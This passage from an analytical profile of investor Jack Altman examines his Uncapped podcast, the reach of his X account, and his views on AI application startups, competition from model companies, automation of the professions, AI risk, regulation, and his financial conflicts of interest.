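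Sam Altman probably made the claim partly because his brother was interviewing him. He was relaxed enough to talk about a competitor's pay offers, which chief executives rarely do in public, and there is "plenty of brotherly banter", according to the notes. Their closeness also made hard questions less likely. A reporter would have wanted to ask about counter-offers, the point Bosworth raised within days. The episode has no chapter on OpenAI's disputed plan to change its corporate structure, which it had revised the month before, or on the copyright lawsuits against the company, though either may have come up in passing. It is also the fourth-shortest of the 52 episodes, little more than a third as long as Andreessen's the week before.

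### Audience and the jaltma account

Few figures are available for the show's audience. The newsletter Sourcery ran its interview with Altman under a headline about "100x growth" after 14 episodes, just after the Andreessen and Sam Altman interviews came out. It didn't specify what had grown, from what starting point or over what period, so the figure doesn't show how large the audience is. The interview was also friendly. The writer said she was "bullish on Jack Altman" and thanked his brother Max for supplying questions.

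In January 2026, with 39 episodes out, Alt Capital's *Uncapped with Jack Altman* had 95 subscribers and 1,617 plays on the podcast app Castbox, or about 41 plays per episode. These figures don't show the size of the whole audience, because Castbox is one app among many. Sourcery also points listeners to Spotify, YouTube, Apple and X, and the a16z copies of the two interviews reached more people whom Castbox wouldn't count.

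As an investor, Altman would gain more from an audience of a few hundred founders looking for money than from a million casual listeners, and he benefits from meeting the guests even if nobody listens. Sourcery reports that the show sped up his learning as an investor but doesn't mention any deal that came from it. The show's benefit, like that of Lattice's articles and interviews, is hard to measure.

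Altman's X account, jaltma, had about 249,000 followers in mid-2026. The notes to every episode link to it, and he ended the Andreessen interview with a question taken from X. An automated sorting of 199 of his posts put about a third under the podcast and about 5% under AI startups. The AI startup share probably understates how much he writes about AI companies, because a post about an interview with an AI founder could have been counted under the podcast. Still, Altman seems to use the account far more to promote conversations than individual investments.

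## What does Altman say about AI?

Altman expects the companies that train large AI models to become enormous, but he thinks the best opportunities for venture investors are in products built on those models. He also expects AI to become good at one profession after another. In his 2025 interviews, he said much less about how fast this would happen, how dangerous it could be or what governments should do about it.

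### Why he backs applications

In June 2025, Altman told Sourcery that Alt Capital was not investing in model companies, which train large, general-purpose AI models. It preferred application companies, which sell a product for a particular job and usually build it on someone else's model. He said he knew less about infrastructure, the technical layer that developers build on, so applications were "the obvious place for me". He also considered them "the best place for venture in 2025".

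Altman's point about his own knowledge is easy to accept. Running Lattice, an application company, taught him how a head of HR chooses software, but not how to judge a team that trains models.

Sourcery doesn't quote an argument for the broader claim, but the size of his fund suggests one. A company can become huge and still be a poor fit for a small fund that invests late. Fund I's largest checks were $12 million, which would buy about 0.012% of a model company valued at $100 billion. Ignoring dilution from later rounds, that company would have to reach $1 trillion for the fund to earn ten times its money, while an application startup valued at $50 million would only have to reach $500 million.

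This reasoning leaves out new model companies, which can also be cheap at the start. A team of 20 can now raise money, release a model within a year and find immediate demand for it, according to the introduction to a February 2026 episode of The a16z Show, a podcast from the venture firm a16z. The price advantage of application companies also shrinks as investors bid up their prices, which Altman was doing by September 2025.

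Martin Casado, an a16z partner who invests in infrastructure, told Altman that most of the value ends up there. He counts AI models as infrastructure. Casado argued that if two dog-walking apps have nearly the same features but one is fast and the other slow, the cause is the technology underneath. He therefore thinks infrastructure companies last longer and sell for more relative to their earnings or revenue. He admitted that his opinion was self-serving and might not be true. Altman replied that the argument made sense, but did not say whether it changed his mind about applications.

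### Could model companies build the same products?

An application company often depends on a supplier that could become its competitor. If a startup shows that lawyers will pay for an AI research tool, the company whose model powers the tool could offer one too.

Altman asked Casado how an investor should think about OpenAI or Anthropic entering a startup's market, and whether it mattered much at Series A or B if the founder was great and the market was big. Casado compared the model companies to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. Every time AWS held its annual conference, worried founders called him because AWS had announced something that competed with them. Yet he couldn't think of a company that AWS had put out of business.

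Casado explained that an independent product needs its own sales force, customer support and technical advantages. A large company shares those services among many products, so it struggles to run a small business inside itself. As long as the market keeps growing, a specialist company can grow with it. Casado added that if the market can't support an independent company, there was no company to build anyway.

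Altman's clearest reply to the objection was "I strongly agree with that," after which he moved on to another subject. Casado mentions in the conversation that GPT-5 had launched that day, which dates the recording to 7 August 2025. The firm a16z first published it on 4 September 2025 as *Jack Altman & Martin Casado on the Future of VC* (2025), and the podcast AI + a16z re-released it on 3 March 2026 as *Jack Altman & Martin Casado on the Future of VC* (2026).

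The AWS comparison is reassuring about large companies that copy a startup's product badly. But a general AI assistant may learn to do the job well enough that customers no longer want a separate product. AWS sold computing power and storage, so somebody else still had to write the legal software. Casado's evidence also leaves out startups that never got funding because investors feared AWS. His last point is true but doesn't help an investor, who has to know beforehand whether the market will support an independent company.

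Something Altman said later in the same conversation counts against his own position. He said that companies with similar products may never compete if they serve different customers, while companies selling different products to the same customer are much more likely to. By that test, a model company is a serious threat to a legal startup once law firms pay for the model company's general assistant.

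The objection had become sharper by February 2026. a16z's *AI's Capital Flywheel* (2026), which features Casado and his colleague Sarah Wang, describes model companies that can raise more money than all the companies built on top of them combined. The episode's introduction says model companies could use that money to take over the whole application business, or the market could split up and favor whoever is closest to the user. "Nobody knows which path wins," the narrator concludes. Altman had agreed with Casado six months earlier, so he wasn't responding to this version of the objection.

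Altman returned to the subject on Uncapped in 2026, discussing AI and traditional software with Kevin Hartz and Bennett Siegel of the venture firm A* in May, and the future of AI labs and of software with Mike Volpi of Hanabi Capital in June, according to Alt Capital's episode notes. The notes list topics but don't include Altman's conclusions. A good test of his view would be whether law firms and other customers renew their contracts with application companies after a model company offers them something similar.

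### A gold rush, good and bad

Altman told Casado that the AI boom was a gold rush "in the good sense". He thought there were far more good ideas than talented people to pursue them, and that getting enough of those people to work on the same idea was one of the hardest problems in AI.

He sounded more uneasy in *Uncapped #35* (2025), his December interview with Trae Stephens of Founders Fund. He associated the gold rush with "get rich quick ideas" and said founders were struggling with a strange situation in which an idea could be new and worth pursuing, yet have 19 companies working on it.

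Stephens was harsher, worrying that AI was drawing the most capable people into easy, crowded businesses when they could be making semiconductors. His complaint applies to some of the companies Altman's strategy would fund, even if they make money. Altman didn't defend the strategy against it, but he had already given a partial answer on another podcast, where he and Kaji briefly discussed AI and inflated valuations. In his notes to the interview, Kaji singles out the advice to back founders you truly believe in, whatever the market is doing. That may help an investor avoid funding yet another copy of an idea, though excellent founders can also choose crowded markets.

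### From programming to structural engineering

In the June 2025 interview with Sourcery, Altman also said AI was already good at programming, voice conversations and chat, and would "keep moving down the list" to become good at being a lawyer, a doctor and a structural engineer. In the published quotations, he gave no dates and didn't say whether he expected fewer people to work in these professions or the same number to get more done.

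Two months later, he was more cautious about programming, the first item on his list. He told Casado that AI coding tools might not yet be as useful to engineers as they felt. He had posted about a study in which programmers believed AI made them about 20% faster, but measurements showed they were about 20% slower. Altman still thought the tools would "clearly" become that useful. Casado expected a tenfold gain in productivity once programmers learned where to use them.

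Altman's optimism about programming has held up well. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the 2025 study is a poor guide to current tools.

Altman asked Casado how confident he was that AI would replace highly skilled work in law, finance, accounting and tax. Casado distinguished between using AI to create something and using it to do a person's job. A model can draw a picture for a tiny fraction of what an artist charges, so the savings are obvious. Automating a job means reproducing what a particular worker does. In August 2025 Casado thought AI was less exact at this and needed a lot of guidance, though he was still investing in companies that were trying to do it.

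Legora's high valuation shows that investors expect lawyers to spend heavily on AI. But its product assists lawyers, who remain responsible for the result. Legora's success would support a modest reading of Altman's prediction, that AI will become good at much of a lawyer's work, but it wouldn't show that clients can do without lawyers.

Progress in programming may also be a misleading guide to the rest of the list. A programmer can often find out within seconds whether code works by running it. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute years later, and a structural engineer can't test a design by putting up the building. AI could still become good at these jobs, but people will need other ways to check its work before they rely on it.

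### How fast, and how dangerous?

Altman has asked about the long-term future of AI more than he has forecast it. In June 2025, he interviewed his brother, Sam Altman, about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sourcery then talked with him for about six minutes about his brother and the timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Sourcery's written account doesn't include a date from Jack Altman.

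In the Casado interview, Jack Altman came closest to giving a view on the pace of AI progress when he drew a comparison with self-driving cars. He said people had been promising them for a long time, and now it looked as though the promise would come true. He seemed to expect the same of AI programming, but he gave no timetable. His case for high startup valuations, which compares AI to the internet and cloud computing, doesn't depend on superintelligence.

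Altman was slightly more forthcoming about safety. Casado complained that academics, investors and founders had wrongly attacked open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt) as too dangerous. Altman asked him for the best case for the other side, and suggested that someone who thought the technology extremely dangerous would have an argument for "massive containment". He then said there was "a lot of incentive for people to be doomery" because gloomy predictions get clicks. He later added that he didn't think either of them was denying that AI had real risks.

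Casado agreed about the risks but doubted that clicks explained the alarm. He said the early internet had brought new kinds of attack, including the Morris worm, which took down computer systems, yet the debate about the internet was balanced. He attributed the alarm more to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which had persuaded influential people to worry before today's models existed.

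Altman's remark about incentives is also a weak argument. Bold optimism attracts publicity too, and a person's reasons for giving a warning don't determine whether it is correct. The exchange shows some impatience with pessimists, but he didn't name the risks he considered real, so it reveals very little about what he would do to make AI safer.

### Regulation and weapons

In the December interview, Stephens said he expected AI companies to keep building until they crossed lines that society found harmful, and that a well-functioning democracy would then set limits. Altman restated this as letting the technology develop and regulating once problems appear, and ended with "right?" He was checking that he had understood his guest, so the restatement is poor evidence that Altman agrees.

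Altman's own comments were narrower. He said of new products on the edge of acceptability, such as prediction markets, that "you do want some of that stuff to get explored". He was torn over AI versions of dead relatives, which he thought might comfort people but had provoked visible disgust. These remarks suggest some sympathy for experimenting before regulating, but they aren't a position on AI law.

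When the conversation turned to war, Altman said space seemed very important and assumed that fighting between human soldiers would decline. He was frustrated by people who enjoy the military's protection but dislike what it does. He then wondered whether their criticism might be useful, and Stephens thought it was, because debate leads to better policy.

Stephens also described a ship's gun that identifies incoming threats and, once a person gives the order, shoots them down by itself. Altman then asked about Silicon Valley's hostility to defense work and didn't say how much autonomy such weapons should have. In May 2026, he and Joe Lonsdale of the venture firm 8VC discussed the "Department of War debate" for about three minutes, according to Alt Capital's notes, which again don't include Altman's own view.

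### What he stands to gain

Altman's opinions about AI match his investments. Sourcery described Alt Capital's portfolio as mostly AI, and his list of things AI does well, or soon will, includes voice conversations, which Retell sells, and law, which Legora serves. If other investors share his enthusiasm, those companies can raise money more easily and at higher prices. But he may well have chosen them because he already held these views.

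Altman's investments show that he acts on what he says. They are weaker evidence of his confidence than if all the money were his own, because a fund's limited partners bear most of its losses.

At Benchmark he has a further stake in applications succeeding, because the firm has backed Legora and the customer-service company Sierra. But Benchmark's new growth fund could also invest in model companies. His statement that "we're not investing in them" applied to Alt Capital in 2025, not to Benchmark.

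Jack Altman's family connection gives him conflicting interests. His brother Sam benefits when people believe that model companies will be enormous and that fears about AI are exaggerated. But Sam's company, OpenAI, could damage Jack's investments by selling its own legal or customer-service products. When Jack told Casado that he wasn't much worried about such competition, he was defending the prospects of his own companies against possible competitors that include OpenAI.

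These interests are a good reason to look for outside evidence, especially on competition from model companies, where Altman has published little more than his agreement with another investor. But they don't make him wrong. The AWS comparison would have the same weaknesses if someone with no investments had made it, and his optimism about programming has held up even though he had reasons to want it to be right.

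One of Altman's likely financial interests even conflicts with his prediction about work. Lattice charges customers per employee, so if AI led them to employ fewer people, any Lattice shares he still owns could lose value.
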